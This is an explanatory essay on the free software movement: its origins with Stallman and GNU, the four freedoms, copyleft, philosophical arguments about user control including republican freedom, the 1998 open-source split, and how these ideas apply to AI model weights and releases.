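# Free software as a political movement: the four freedoms, their critics, and user control over AI models

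## Where the movement came from and what the four freedoms say

The free software movement is a political campaign to give people control over the computer programs they use. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started it in 1983. Members call a program free software if its users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. If users lack even one of these freedoms, the program is proprietary, or nonfree, and members regard it as an injustice however well it works. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the movement's official definition, compares it to free speech as opposed to free beer.

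### Source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A line of it might be "if balance < 0 then charge_fee". Anyone who knows a little programming can see what that line does and how to change it. A computer's processor cannot run source code directly, so in most cases a program called a compiler first translates it into machine code, a long string of numbers that stand for tiny steps such as fetching a value or jumping to another instruction. The translation usually removes the programmer's names and explanatory notes, along with much of the visible structure.

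When a company sells only the machine code, its customers can therefore run the program but can hardly read it. An expert can work backwards from the numbers, but the process is slow and leaves gaps. Customers who want the fee rule changed have to ask the company.

The movement defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in", which in practice means whatever the developers edit. This definition will matter a great deal for AI models. Deliberately scrambled code does not count as source code. In a sentence added since April 2024, the GNU Project also excludes machine code released under a free licence, unless the developer maintains the program by editing the machine code.

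### From MIT to GNU

Stallman joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1971. The lab's programmers had written their own operating system (the software that manages a computer and lets other programs run on it), and they shared their work with anyone who asked. Stallman recalls in *The GNU Project*, a 1998 memoir, that if you saw someone using an interesting program, you could ask for the source code, read it, and reuse parts of it in a new program. The programmers didn't call this free software because the term didn't exist yet.

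The custom broke down in the early 1980s. In 1981 a spin-off company, Symbolics, hired away nearly all the lab's programmers. When the lab bought a new computer in 1982, its administrators chose the manufacturer's proprietary operating system over the lab's own. Other modern computers of the period also came with proprietary systems, and customers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a promise to keep the software secret, just to get a copy that would run.

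One episode from these years has become the movement's founding story. The lab's printer was extremely frustrating to use because its control program lacked certain features. Stallman asked for the source code, but someone bound by a nondisclosure agreement refused to give it to the lab. Stallman was very angry, and he concluded that if he signed such agreements himself, he would be doing the same thing to everyone else.

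That left him, as he saw it, with three options. He could make good money writing proprietary software, he could leave computing and waste his skills, or he could write an operating system that people were free to share, since nobody can use a computer without one. He announced this last plan on 27 September 1983 and named the system GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix".

Stallman modeled GNU on Unix, a proprietary operating system, so that Unix users could switch easily and because its design suited volunteers. *The GNU Manifesto* (Stallman, 1985) explains that a Unix system contains hundreds of small programs with separate documentation, so people who never met could each replace one and expect the pieces to fit together. Stallman resigned from MIT in January 1984 so that the university could not claim to own the work, although the head of the lab let him keep using its facilities.

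The manifesto appealed for money, machines and labour, and it made two rather different arguments. The first was that programmers have a duty to each other, because the Golden Rule obliges a person who likes a program to share it with others who like it. The second was that if everyone had the source code, users would no longer be "at the mercy of one programmer or company". The manifesto argues the first more warmly, but the second has become the centre of the movement's case.

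Stallman and several friends founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a charity, to pay for the work. According to its newsletter, *GNU's Bulletin, Volume 1 No.1* (1986), the FSF became a legal corporation at the beginning of October 1985 and had one full-time paid employee four months later. In February 1989 Stallman released the first version of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the license that most GNU software still uses. By 1990 the system was almost complete except for its kernel, the core that runs the other programs. Linus Torvalds wrote a kernel called Linux in 1991 and made it free software in 1992. Combined with GNU, it gave the movement a complete free operating system, which the FSF calls GNU/Linux and nearly everyone else calls Linux. In 1998 part of the community dropped the moral language and began to speak of "open source".

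### The four freedoms

The current definition numbers the freedoms from zero.

Freedom 0 is "the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". A bakery can use a free spreadsheet for payroll, and a political party can use it to plan a campaign even if the spreadsheet's author detests the party. Only the user's purpose counts, and the user doesn't have to tell the author what it is. Freedom 0 grants permission to run the program but doesn't guarantee that it works. Even a program that fails every time satisfies Freedom 0, because the other freedoms let users fix it.

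Freedom 1 is the freedom to study how the program works and to change it so that "it does your computing as you wish". A shopkeeper whose till prints receipts only in English can add Spanish, or pay any willing programmer to add it, and nobody else gets to decide whether the change is an improvement. Users need the source code to do this, and they must also be able to run the changed version. The GNU Project therefore does not count software as free when it comes inside a device that runs the manufacturer's versions but blocks the user's, a practice that critics call tivoization.

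Freedom 2 is "the freedom to redistribute copies so you can help others". A teacher can give or sell every pupil in the class a copy of a drawing program to take home, without asking anyone's permission. It would be odd to demand the same freedom for a physical object such as a chair, but the GNU Project argues that software is different because people can easily copy and change it, and that users should benefit from that ease as much as developers do.

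Freedom 3 is "the freedom to distribute copies of your modified versions to others". Someone who has added very large type to an email program for a parent with poor eyesight can publish that version for others to use. This again requires the source code. Users may also keep their changes private and don't have to tell anyone that they exist.

To count as free, a program must offer all four freedoms to everyone who obtains a copy. The GNU Project recognises that some proprietary programs fall further short than others but considers them all equally unethical. A licence therefore makes a program nonfree if it excludes businesses, or if the author can revoke it from users who have done nothing wrong. Minor conditions are acceptable. For example, an author may require changed versions to carry a different name, as long as this does not in practice stop people from releasing them.

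### How two freedoms became four

The earliest known version of the definition appeared in the February 1986 newsletter and had two points. The first was the freedom to copy a program and pass it on to one's neighbours. The second was the freedom to change it, "so that you can control it instead of it controlling you", which required users to have the source code. Studying the program had appeared as a further benefit by 1988, in the Free Software Foundation's *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 5, June, 1988* (1988), but the definition still had two points.

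The four freedoms are numbered from 0 by accident, not as a joke about programmers' habit of counting from zero. According to a footnote in the GNU Project's definition, there were three freedoms around 1990, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The movement then realised that it had never explicitly listed the freedom to run the program. This freedom was more basic than the others and had to come first, so they made it freedom 0 rather than renumber the rest.

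The date in that footnote does not fit the foundation's newsletters. *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 12, January, 1992* (Friedman, Lord and colleagues, 1992) still listed "two specific freedoms", as did *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 20, January, 1996* (Weisshaus, Hagerty and colleagues, 1996). *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 24, March, 1998* (Bushnell, Ney and Wendt, 1998) listed three, with the distribution of changed versions as a separate freedom, but did not include the freedom to run the program. The newsletters are a better guide to when the foundation's published wording changed, because they date from the time and the footnote is a recollection. Stallman may already have been speaking of three freedoms around 1990 while the newsletter's editors kept reprinting an old paragraph.

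Although the list of freedoms grew, most of freedom 3 was already in the 1986 newsletter, which promised that users could improve GNU and exchange their changes. Freedom 0 was new, and it is the one that rules out any licence forbidding harmful uses.

### Licences and copyleft

Copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it, with some exceptions. Publishing the source code is therefore not enough to make a program free, because other people can read the code but generally can't legally reuse it. The author also has to give them permission through a licence, which may include conditions.

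An author could also give up the copyright and put the program in the public domain. The program would then be free, but anyone could change it a little and sell the result as proprietary software. To prevent this, Stallman kept the copyright and used it for the opposite of its normal purpose. He called this copyleft, after a joke his friend Don Hopkins had written on an envelope: "Copyleft—all rights reversed."

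The GPL is the best-known copyleft licence. Suppose A writes a calendar program, company B improves it, and C is B's customer.

1. A holds the copyright and releases the calendar under the GPL. Everyone now has permission to run, copy, change and distribute it, on one main condition: whoever distributes it must pass on the same permissions and make the source code available.
2. B adds reminders. As long as B uses the new version only in its own office, it owes nobody anything.
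3. B sells the new version to C, and now the condition applies. B must license the whole program to C under the GPL and must let C have the source code, including the code for the reminders.
4. C can study the reminders, change them, or publish them for the world. If C distributes the program, C has to meet the same condition.
5. If B withholds the source code, B has no permission to distribute A's work at all, and A can sue for infringement of copyright.

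If B builds A's code into a larger program and distributes it, the same rule requires the larger program to be free and copylefted too. Otherwise B could avoid the condition by putting everything new into a separate proprietary part. The FSF makes exceptions where it sees a tactical advantage. For instance, it lets proprietary programs use the GNU C library, because every rival system already had such a library and a ban would only have discouraged people from using GNU's.

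A permissive licence is a free licence without the copyleft condition. If A had chosen one, B could have sold C only the machine code and forbidden C to copy it. A's original calendar would still be free for anyone who wanted it, but C would have no freedom over the version C uses.

This happened on a large scale with the X Window System, software from MIT for drawing windows on a screen. MIT released it under a permissive licence, and computer companies soon added it to their proprietary Unix systems, in machine code only and under nondisclosure agreements. Stallman points out that X was therefore free software by the terms of MIT's release, but the average user's copy was proprietary. The developers of X were content with this because they wanted many users. Stallman wanted every user to be free, and copyleft follows from that aim. The GNU Project still accepts permissively licensed programs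 as free and ethical, and only advises authors to prefer copyleft.

Some critics call copyleft coercive because it dictates terms to B. The law professor Lawrence Lessig answered them in a foreword to Stallman's *Free Software, Free Society* (2015). He argued that nobody calls it coercion when Microsoft refuses to let people distribute changed versions of its Office programs without paying, so the GPL's condition is not coercion either. This seems right as a point about the law, but the comparison is awkward for the movement, which thinks Microsoft's refusal is unjust. To defend copyleft on moral grounds, the movement has to argue from what the condition does for C.

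The four freedoms allow people to sell software. Stallman, who had no job at the time, sold tapes of GNU Emacs, his text editor and the first GNU program to become popular, by post for $150 to people without an internet connection. The FSF took over the business and for years got most of its income from such sales. Stallman then earned his living by teaching people to use the programs and adapting them for customers. In the manifesto, he had confusingly promised to give GNU away "free". He later added a footnote admitting that the wording was careless and that he had meant nobody would have to pay for permission to use the system. A seller of free software cannot stop buyers from making more copies, which presumably limits the price.

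### AI models and their parts

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is also software, but people write only part of it. Its developers start with training data, usually an enormous amount, which may be text, code, images or other material. They write training code that runs the data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers so that its predictions (of the next word in a text, for example) come closer to the data. The result is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called the weights. A separate and much shorter program uses the weights to turn a user's question into an answer. Nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads source code, but people can still change what the model does without starting again. They can fine-tune it, which means adjusting the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's letters.

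Models reach users in three ways. With remote access only, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send in questions over the internet. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and people with powerful enough machines can run and fine-tune the model themselves under the developer's licence, but the training data and code may stay secret. With a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training data and code. Stallman told Hall in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, a 2026 email exchange, that most of the language models people hear about are available by remote access only. He calls this arrangement Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS), meaning that a program on someone else's server does users' own computing for them, and he rejects it. He had recently heard of one language model that seemed to come with its training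 inputs, and said that if this was true, the movement would describe it as free.

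## The free software position: users must control the programs they run

The free software movement's central argument is about power. People now do much of their work, reading and talking through programs, so whoever controls a program has some control over how its users do these things. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, gives the argument in full. It runs roughly like this:

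1. People use programs to carry out activities of their own, such as keeping accounts or writing to friends.
2. The code determines how a program does these jobs, so whoever can change the code decides how it does them.
3. Either the users can change the code, or only somebody else can, usually the developer.
4. If only the developer can change it, the developer decides how other people carry out their own activities. That is power over those people.
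5. Nobody should have this kind of power over others, however they use it.
6. So anyone who gives people a program without the freedom to control it does them an injustice.

Suppose a plumber sends invoices with a proprietary program, and the company that owns it starts printing an advertisement at the foot of every invoice. The plumber can complain, put up with it, or move years of records to another company's program, where the same thing could happen. If the program were free software, the plumber could remove the advertisement or pay someone to remove it.

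Stallman's slogan is that if the users don't control the program, the program controls the users. A program has no aims of its own, so this is shorthand for the developer controlling the users through the program.

People depend on the makers of most things they buy, but proprietary software also prevents them from going to someone else for changes. A car owner who dislikes how the manufacturer tuned the engine can have any mechanic adjust it without the manufacturer's permission. Stallman adds that proprietary software now obstructs even people who like to tinker with their cars, because cars contain it too.

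The argument's moral force depends on the fifth step, which Stallman doesn't derive from any theory. He says that freedom means having control over your own life, and expects readers to agree. Philosophical critics mostly attack this step, asking how a developer can wrong people who chose to accept the program.

The argument for free software is about people, although the movement's name suggests it is about programs. Hill, in *Freedom for Users, Not for Software*, points out that the four freedoms are easy to read as a list of qualities a program should have. Stallman cares about users in the same way that free speech campaigners care about speakers. The distinction matters because a program can have a free licence and still leave its users dependent on someone else, for instance when it runs on a company's server.

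### Individual and collective control

The free software movement holds that control has to be collective as well as individual. Freedoms 0 and 1, to run the program and to change it, give each user control over their own copy. Freedoms 2 and 3, to share copies and changed versions, let any group of users control the program together. Collective control is the movement's answer to the objection that the right to change source code looks worthless to most people because they can't program.

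Suppose that 5,000 dental surgeries use the same appointments program, and it sends patients' names to an advertising firm. With only freedoms 0 and 1, each surgery could remove the code that does this, but it would have to find and pay its own programmer and couldn't share the repaired version, so most wouldn't bother. With all four freedoms, one surgery could pay for the repair and publish it, and the other 4,999 could install it without reading the code.

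Collective control alone would not be enough either. If the surgeries could change the program only by majority vote, one with unusual needs would be subject to the other surgeries' decisions instead of the company's. Because every user may also change their own copy, a minority can keep a separate version, called a fork.

People who can't program still have to trust somebody, but free software lets them choose whom, because no one has the exclusive right to repair it. This seems a good answer for popular programs, which attract plenty of programmers, but a much weaker one for a program with 200 users and no programmer among them. Villa (2016), a lawyer speaking at the movement's LibrePlanet conference, argued that the four freedoms, as the movement interprets them, are not enough for the vast majority of users.

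### The argument from sharing

Stallman also thinks it is wrong in itself for a licence to forbid the owner of a program from giving a friend a copy, because, as he writes in his memoir, "helping other people is the basis of society". This argument doesn't depend on control. It applies even to a proprietary chess program so good that nobody wants to change it, sold by a company that will never touch it again, where the worry about power has little force.

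Stallman objects to licences that make users promise not to share a program. When a friend asks for a copy, a user who has made that promise must either refuse the friend or break the promise. He considers keeping the promise evil and breaking it a lesser evil, and he thinks an upright person would never have made it.

This also has a political side. The GNU Project's *GNU & The Free Software Foundation* describes users of proprietary software as "divided and helpless" because they may not share the program and usually can't get its source code, so each of them deals with the company alone.

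In the 1985 GNU Manifesto, Stallman treated sharing as a duty. But in a later essay he argued that nobody has to offer anyone a copy, and that a person who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs no one. He considered it wrong to give someone a program and then forbid them to pass it on, because this stops the recipient and others from helping each other.

### The argument from abuse

Stallman also predicts that developers who have power over their users will be tempted to abuse it. The GNU Project keeps a directory of what it calls proprietary malware, and by Stallman's count it listed around 600 malicious functions in April 2023.

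In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers, after learning that the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded the money and apologised, but its customers had found out that it could remove books from their devices. In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey, which had accused it of recording what people watched on 11 million televisions without their knowledge.

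Other cases involve no spying or deletion, only a change of terms. Kooyman (2026), in *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, an article for the FSF, describes two that affected schools. Google announced that schools which refuse its AI features will lose Google Search too, and Microsoft withdrew email and other services from the no-charge version of its education package. Schools that keep years of email and coursework with one company can't easily leave when the terms change. (Both cases involve online services, so a free licence on the software would not by itself have protected the schools.)

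Opponents of proprietary software have collected six hundred bad features, which is enough to show that abuse is widespread but not what share of proprietary programs is abusive. Some of the features they criticize also help users. Stallman describes Windows and Google's Chrome browser as having a "universal back door" because a company can change them remotely without asking. Companies use the same mechanism to repair security holes on millions of machines whose owners would never do it themselves.

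Stallman holds that the developer's power over users is unjust in itself, so the movement's argument doesn't depend on every developer being abusive. He also holds that the temptation to misuse that power makes matters worse.

### The comparison with republican freedom

According to an old idea that philosophers call republican, after the Roman republic, power over people wrongs them even when nobody uses it. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans considered a slave unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed, because the slave still depended on the master's will.

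Pettit, a leading defender of the view, defines domination in terms of interference. Someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (attaching a penalty counts), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates you in that choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. In his example, employees can speak freely at election time only because their employer, who could fire them for their political opinions, allows it.

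A well-meaning software company is in much the same position as this employer. It can remove an option by dropping a feature, or attach a penalty by charging for something that used to cost nothing. Software can also misrepresent options. Stallman told Hall that outsiders had installed modified software on mobile phones over the radio network. When the owner tried to switch the phone off, it appeared to shut down normally but kept transmitting. Customers of a company that would never do such things are better off than those phone owners, but on the republican view they are still not free, because they depend on the company's goodwill.

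Stallman's essay does not appeal to republican philosophy. The people who connect it to free software are mainly programmers and activists. *The free software movement is a political movement*, a blog post, uses the phrase "freedom in the older republican sense" and calls the tie between vendor and user "a relation of domination". In *Against Software Tyranny*, Oliva makes a similar argument without using the word "republican". He says that a developer who gives up some power when it suits him is still a despot, though an enlightened one. Another post, *The Master and the Slave, the Open and the Free*, compares developers and users to Roman masters and slaves. Its reading of Rome is almost the opposite of Pettit's, since it equates Roman freedom with the master's right to do as he pleases with his property, but it reaches the same ideal that nobody should have a master.

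Philosophers have applied republican ideas to digital platforms. Hoeksema (2023), in *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism*, discusses the claim that social media companies dominate citizens because they can interfere with online speech at will. Hoeksema adds that the right to leave is a poor remedy, because governments increasingly run their own services on the same companies' infrastructure, and a person who quits a platform may still have to deal with its owner. Platforms also lead people to accept their terms as normal. If this is right, it helps the free software movement answer the objection that unhappy users can simply switch.

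Even so, a careful republican would probably stop short of Stallman's conclusion. Pettit reserves his serious complaint for power over basic liberties, meaning choices that matter for a flourishing life, such as managing your own affairs or communicating with others. A proprietary email program plausibly involves such a liberty, but Stallman also condemns a proprietary solitaire game, which probably doesn't. Pettit also asks only for enough protection that people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms or the risk of disgrace can sometimes provide it. Strong privacy law and a real choice of suppliers might therefore satisfy Pettit, but not Stallman, who accepts nothing less than the four freedoms.

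Philosophers also disagree about whether a company can be the wrongdoer. For Pettit, the dominating agent can be a collective body. Niko Kolodny, the critic Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious wrong is being ranked below another person in a hierarchy, and that only natural persons can be in this relation. On Kolodny's account, the plumber can't be a software company's inferior, so the movement would have to describe the injustice in some other way.

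Free software fits the republican ideal better than a republic does in one respect. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that citizens need enough collective power to resist their government, but that this power also lets them dominate any individual. Users of free software largely escape this problem because a program, unlike a country's laws, can exist in as many versions as people are willing to maintain. A group that changes a program gains no power over the copy of someone who prefers the old version.

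### How the movement acts on the argument

If useful programs are unjust, people need replacements for them. Writing those replacements is the movement's oldest tactic, and it continues. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026), a monthly newsletter, announced twenty-one new releases of GNU programs for November 2026. It also covered GNU Boot, a replacement for the proprietary software that starts a computer.

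Phones are a large gap in free software. In 2025 the FSF announced LibrePhone, a project to help close it. Ermert writes in *Richard Stallman*, a report on Stallman's talk in Munich, that the project will build on versions of Android that are already partly free. Some gaps are harder to close. Stallman told the audience that the free software movement can't even write a free compiler for Nvidia's graphics chips, because it doesn't know what instructions the chips execute.

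Copyleft keeps other people from making the replacements proprietary. Oliva explains it using the GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?*, which defines freedom as the ability to make decisions that mainly affect yourself, and power as the ability to make decisions that affect others more than you. Choosing a licence for other people's copies is therefore power. A permissive licence gives every recipient the power to restrict the next user, whereas copyleft passes on the freedoms without that power. This is a better reply to the charge of coercion than Lessig's comparison with Microsoft, because it gives a reason why copyleft's condition is fair and Microsoft's isn't.

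The movement also campaigns, often for free software in schools. Stallman argues that schools should teach only free software, because teaching a proprietary program makes pupils dependent on its owner. He proposes a rule that pupils who bring software to class must share it with everyone, including its source code. Kooyman's article ends with a petition asking schools to give students free software.

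The FSF also runs a campaign called Defective by Design against digital rights management (DRM), software that stops people from copying or using films, books and games in ways the publisher dislikes. The FSF calls it "digital restrictions management". DRM depends on users being unable to change the program, because they would otherwise remove the restriction. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 also restricts breaking DRM. The FSF's December 2026 newsletter reported that Nintendo had used the act against software for modified Switch game consoles, disabling 144 tools.

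Governments are the other main audience. Stallman argues that a public agency does its computing on the people's behalf and so has a duty to keep control of it. A proprietary program may be secure against strangers but not against its own developer, who may be under pressure from a foreign government. In Munich, he criticised the city for abandoning LiMux, its own version of GNU/Linux, and going back to Microsoft. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, also builds on the four freedoms in its *Consultation response on EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), but it uses the term "digital sovereignty" and says that free software reduces dependence on a few big technology firms. Officials probably find this easier to accept than the claim that proprietary software is unjust.

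Several organisations with similar names do this work. The FSF, in Boston, sponsors GNU, publishes the GPL and takes the strictest line. FSF Europe, founded in 2001, is a separate body that supports the same four freedoms but sets its own policy. In 2021 it announced that it could not work with the FSF after Stallman returned to the FSF's board. Its best-known campaign, Public Money? Public Code!, asks governments to release the software they pay for under free licences. In November 2026 it accused Google of gradually taking away the freedom that Android once offered, including the freedom to install software from any source.

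The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity founded in New York in 2006, gives free software projects such as Git a legal and financial home. It also enforces the GPL, in court if necessary. In 2021 it sued the television maker Vizio for the source code of the copyleft programs in its televisions. Copyright holders usually bring such cases, but the Conservancy sued as a buyer of the televisions, which fits the movement's argument that the freedoms belong to users.

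### What the position asks of people

A developer's main obligation is never to distribute a program without the four freedoms. Stallman said at the 2014 Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany, that a person who must choose between contributing to proprietary software and doing nothing should do nothing.

Stallman thinks that people who run proprietary software wrong themselves, and often others as well. Someone who made calls with Skype, for example, needed the other person to run Skype too. Stallman therefore argues that users should reject nonfree software on any computer they own or regularly use, reject service as a software substitute (SaaSS), and give their reasons when they refuse. In Munich he told students to refuse if their university asked them to use nonfree programs. If an exam required one, he said, they should press the university to provide the machine.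 For a video meeting, they should find someone willing to let them join through that person's connection.

Stallman lives this way himself. He told Hall that he never runs nonfree software, carries no mobile phone, and deals with US government agencies by letter or telephone. He pays in cash for everything except airline tickets and a few household bills. He has never ordered anything over the internet, but friends occasionally order things for him, and he pays them back. He says these favours take away little of his friends' remaining privacy. He may well be right, but his way of life still depends on people who don't share it. The student in the video meeting also depends on somebody else to run the proprietary program.

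The FSF admits that strict compliance is hard. In its guide to ethical gifts for the 2026 holidays, it said it could not offer readers any smartphone or modern laptop that truly respected their rights.

The position allows no exceptions in principle, even for a harmless program that costs nothing, but Stallman has made some. GNU's programmers wrote their early programs on proprietary Unix systems, and Stallman defended this by analogy with violence in self-defence. He argued that using a proprietary program, though still an evil, was legitimate if it was crucial for writing a free replacement. His classroom rule also lets pupils bring in proprietary software to work out how it functions. In his essay, he relies on refusal, persuasion and replacement to end proprietary software, and doesn't ask for a law against it.

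Hill describes a stranger compromise, which involves the nonfree code that runs on small processors inside laptop parts such as the wireless card. The FSF has worked to move this code off the computer's main drive and into those processors, where it counts as hardware and the rule no longer applies. Hill asks whether this makes anyone more free. The arrangement has some merit if nobody can change the code once the part has left the factory, because the manufacturer then has no continuing power over the owner. But the owner can't change the code either.

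## The open-source position: freedom as a practical advantage

Many people who write and use free software don't think proprietary software is unjust. They like nearly the same licences as the free software movement, but for a practical reason, because they think more people will improve a program if anyone may read, change and share it. This position has been called "open source" since 1998, and it is now much better known than the movement it came from. Stallman told Hall that most people have heard only of open source and believe he supports it.

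### The split of 1998

Eric Raymond, a programmer who had contributed to GNU in the 1980s, wanted to know why Linux worked so well with thousands of contributors. Under a rule of thumb called Brooks's law, a project that large should have been a mess. Raymond (1999), in *The Revenge of the Hackers*, explains that the work N programmers do grows in proportion to N, but the complexity and bugs grow with N², because any two programmers may have to coordinate. Ten programmers make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

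Raymond tried Linus Torvalds's methods on fetchmail, a small email program of his own. *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman (Williams, 2002), describes how Raymond released new versions early and often, and how users sent back bug reports and suggestions. The program turned out surprisingly sturdy. One likely reason is that a user who finds a bug only has to tell the maintainer, not every other user, so the number of conversations grows in proportion to the number of users rather than its square. Raymond wrote this up as "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", which compared GNU's centrally planned programs to cathedrals and Linux to a bazaar.

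Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer manuals, heard Raymond present the essay in Germany in May 1997 and invited him to give it again in California. Some of the audience there came from Netscape, whose web browser was losing market share to Microsoft's. On 22 January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the browser's source code, and its chief executive cited Raymond's work as an inspiration.

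Raymond wanted other companies to follow. On 3 February he met a few Linux supporters at VA Research, a Silicon Valley company that sold Linux workstations. Christine Peterson, who ran a nanotechnology think tank, had thought of the term "open source" but felt she had no standing in the group, so she began using it in conversation. It caught on, and Torvalds endorsed it the next day. In April O'Reilly held a meeting of leading developers. Nine of the fifteen people there voted for the new term, and everyone agreed to use it with the press. O'Reilly hadn't invited Stallman. He told Williams that he had found Stallman inflexible by email but later wished he had invited him.

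Raymond telephoned Stallman to ask him to adopt the term "open source". Stallman told Hall that he had misgivings he couldn't yet state clearly and would think about it. He went through the material Raymond had sent, concluded that the group wanted to play down the idea of freedom and not just the confusing word "free", and refused the next day.

Raymond remembered it slightly differently. In the campaign's own 1998 account, preserved as Tech Insider's *History of the Open Source effort*, he wrote that Stallman "flirted with adopting the term, then changed his mind". Both men may be right, because "I'll think about it" can sound like interest to the person asking. Stallman was recalling the call 28 years later, but he certainly decided quickly. He publicly rejected the term in *It's Still Free Software* (Stallman, 1998) on 16 February, thirteen days after the meeting at VA Research.

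### The Open Source Definition

Bruce Perens already had a definition the campaign could use. As leader of Debian, a GNU/Linux system built by volunteers, he had drafted the Debian Free Software Guidelines in 1997 to decide which programs Debian could include. Perens (1999) recounts in *The Open Source Definition* how he removed the references to Debian and renamed the document. He also applied to register "open source" as a trademark, through a corporation he had set up for Debian. He later transferred the mark to Raymond, and the two founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to manage it and the campaign. The GNU Project's *Why “Free Software” is better than “Open Source”* points out that the trademark plan failed because the term was too descriptive, so the law doesn't stop a company from misusing it.

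The definition sets conditions that a program's licence must meet:

- Anyone may sell the program or give it away as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
- The source code must be available, in the form a programmer would prefer to edit.
- People may change the program and distribute their versions under the original terms. The author may require a new name for those versions, or ask that changes travel as separate "patch" files.
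- The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work.
- Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights automatically, whatever product it came with.
- The licence may not restrict other programs that happen to be on the same disc.

Perens had practical reasons for several of these. The University of California had released a circuit-design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens sympathised, but people who had built on the program were still bound by the restriction after apartheid ended.

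The four freedoms describe what users are able to do, whereas the Open Source Definition describes what a licence must say. They almost always admit the same programs. Stallman, in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, writes that as far as he knows, all existing free source code would also qualify as open source. The exceptions go the other way, and he gives three kinds:

1. A few open-source licences are too strict to be free. The licence of Open Watcom, a compiler, doesn't let people make a changed version and use it privately.
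2. Trademark rules can take away what a copyright licence grants. Stallman thinks the compiler for the Rust language may be nonfree, because nobody may sell copies or distribute changed versions without removing every use of the trademark. He admits that it isn't clear what this requires in practice.
3. Source code can be free when the copy inside a device is not. Many Android products contain Linux, whose source code anyone may change, but refuse to run a changed version.

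Only the third matters to many people. It arises because the Open Source Definition covers the source code's licence but barely covers the machine that runs the program. The definition also fits AI models badly, since they consist of weights as well as code, and the OSI published a separate one for them in 2024.

### The pragmatists' case

The pragmatists' first claim is that open development produces better software. According to the press release from O'Reilly's April meeting, hundreds or thousands of developers test, inspect and fix an open-source program, which is more checking than any company can afford. The release compared this to peer review in science and added that having so many testers also speeds up development. O'Reilly could point to the internet, whose users already depended on the free software programs BIND, which turns names such as amazon.com into numerical addresses,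 and Sendmail, which delivered much of the world's email.

Perens added an economic argument. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so several companies can share the cost of writing one and each get the whole program. Volunteers will help too if they know that nobody can take their work, sell it and shut them out. Customers don't depend on one supplier, because any competent firm can support the program.

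The second claim is that moral language drives away the companies whose help the software needs. Raymond thought the term "free software" had done enormous damage, partly because it was ambiguous but mainly because managers associated it with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He knew this was unfair to the FSF but thought that didn't matter, because the FSF's evangelism had backfired whatever its real views were. He wanted to reach the chief executives of the largest American companies with "pragmatic tales" of reliability and low cost. Linux needed these companies' products as well as their business, and Raymond didn't feel safe until July 1998, when Oracle and Informix announced that their databases would run on Linux.

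Companies that sell proprietary software have reason to dislike the movement's message that their business is unjust. By contrast, O'Reilly & Associates (1998) reported that the developers at the April meeting regarded commercial development as "part of the picture".

Raymond made the third claim, that results, not sermons, persuade people, in reply to Stallman's complaint that open-source advocates avoided talking about freedom. Raymond (1999), in *Shut Up And Show Them The Code*, agreed that they avoided it but said they did so for tactical reasons. He wrote that programmers enjoy arguments about principle and are puzzled when the other 95 per cent of people don't respond. He considered Stallman a superb programmer, but said that as an evangelist to the mainstream he had been "one fifteen-year long continuous disaster". Raymond's evidence was that journalists who used to call free software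 a crackpot idea had begun to praise open source within fourteen months. He argued that if Stallman's language had worked, this would have happened five or ten years sooner.

The timing doesn't prove as much as Raymond thought. Netscape made its decision before anyone at VA Research had heard the term "open source", so the new name can't have caused it, although Raymond's practical argument apparently did help. Linux also improved a great deal in 1998, and investors were eager for anything to do with the internet. For most of those fifteen years, Stallman had no complete free system to show. Executives who ignored him in 1988 may have done so because an unfinished operating system was no use to them, rather than because they objected to his moral argument.

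Raymond's claim that the two camps differ only over tactics holds for some people. Perens, for example, called the Open Source Definition "a bill of rights for the computer user", which suggests that he cared about freedom. He left the OSI after a year. In *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, Perens (1999) explained that open source had got the world's attention, and that the next stage was to teach people about the freedoms, which the campaign had played down. He also complained that companies were already abusing the open-source label.

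### Torvalds and the fair exchange

Torvalds disagrees with Stallman about principle. In *The Torvalds Transcript*, a 2007 interview with Babcock, he said that the FSF considers proprietary software evil and that he just doesn't care about it. He called open source "a superior way of working together and generating code" and said it is better in the way that science is better than alchemy. Whether or not alchemists are wicked, they work in secret, so they can't build on each other's results.

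Torvalds still chose the movement's own licence, the GPL, and he defends it as a fair exchange. Linux's first licence told people to give all the source code back and never to charge money. He banned charging because, as a poor student, he was irritated at having to pay $169 for a system called Minix. In *An Ode to GPLv2*, Torvalds (2006) says it took him a few months to see that he had wanted people to "give back in kind", and that money wasn't the point. He calls this tit-for-tat and thinks anyone can accept it, whatever their politics. People may even use Linux for bad purposes so long as they return their improvements.

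On this view nobody needs to be generous, and Torvalds says the licence "allows everybody to be selfish". A company that makes network cards can write the few thousand lines of code that let Linux use its card, and in return it gets a whole operating system that other people maintain. Someone who uses the system without contributing doesn't burden the others, but can't expect them to attend to his particular needs.

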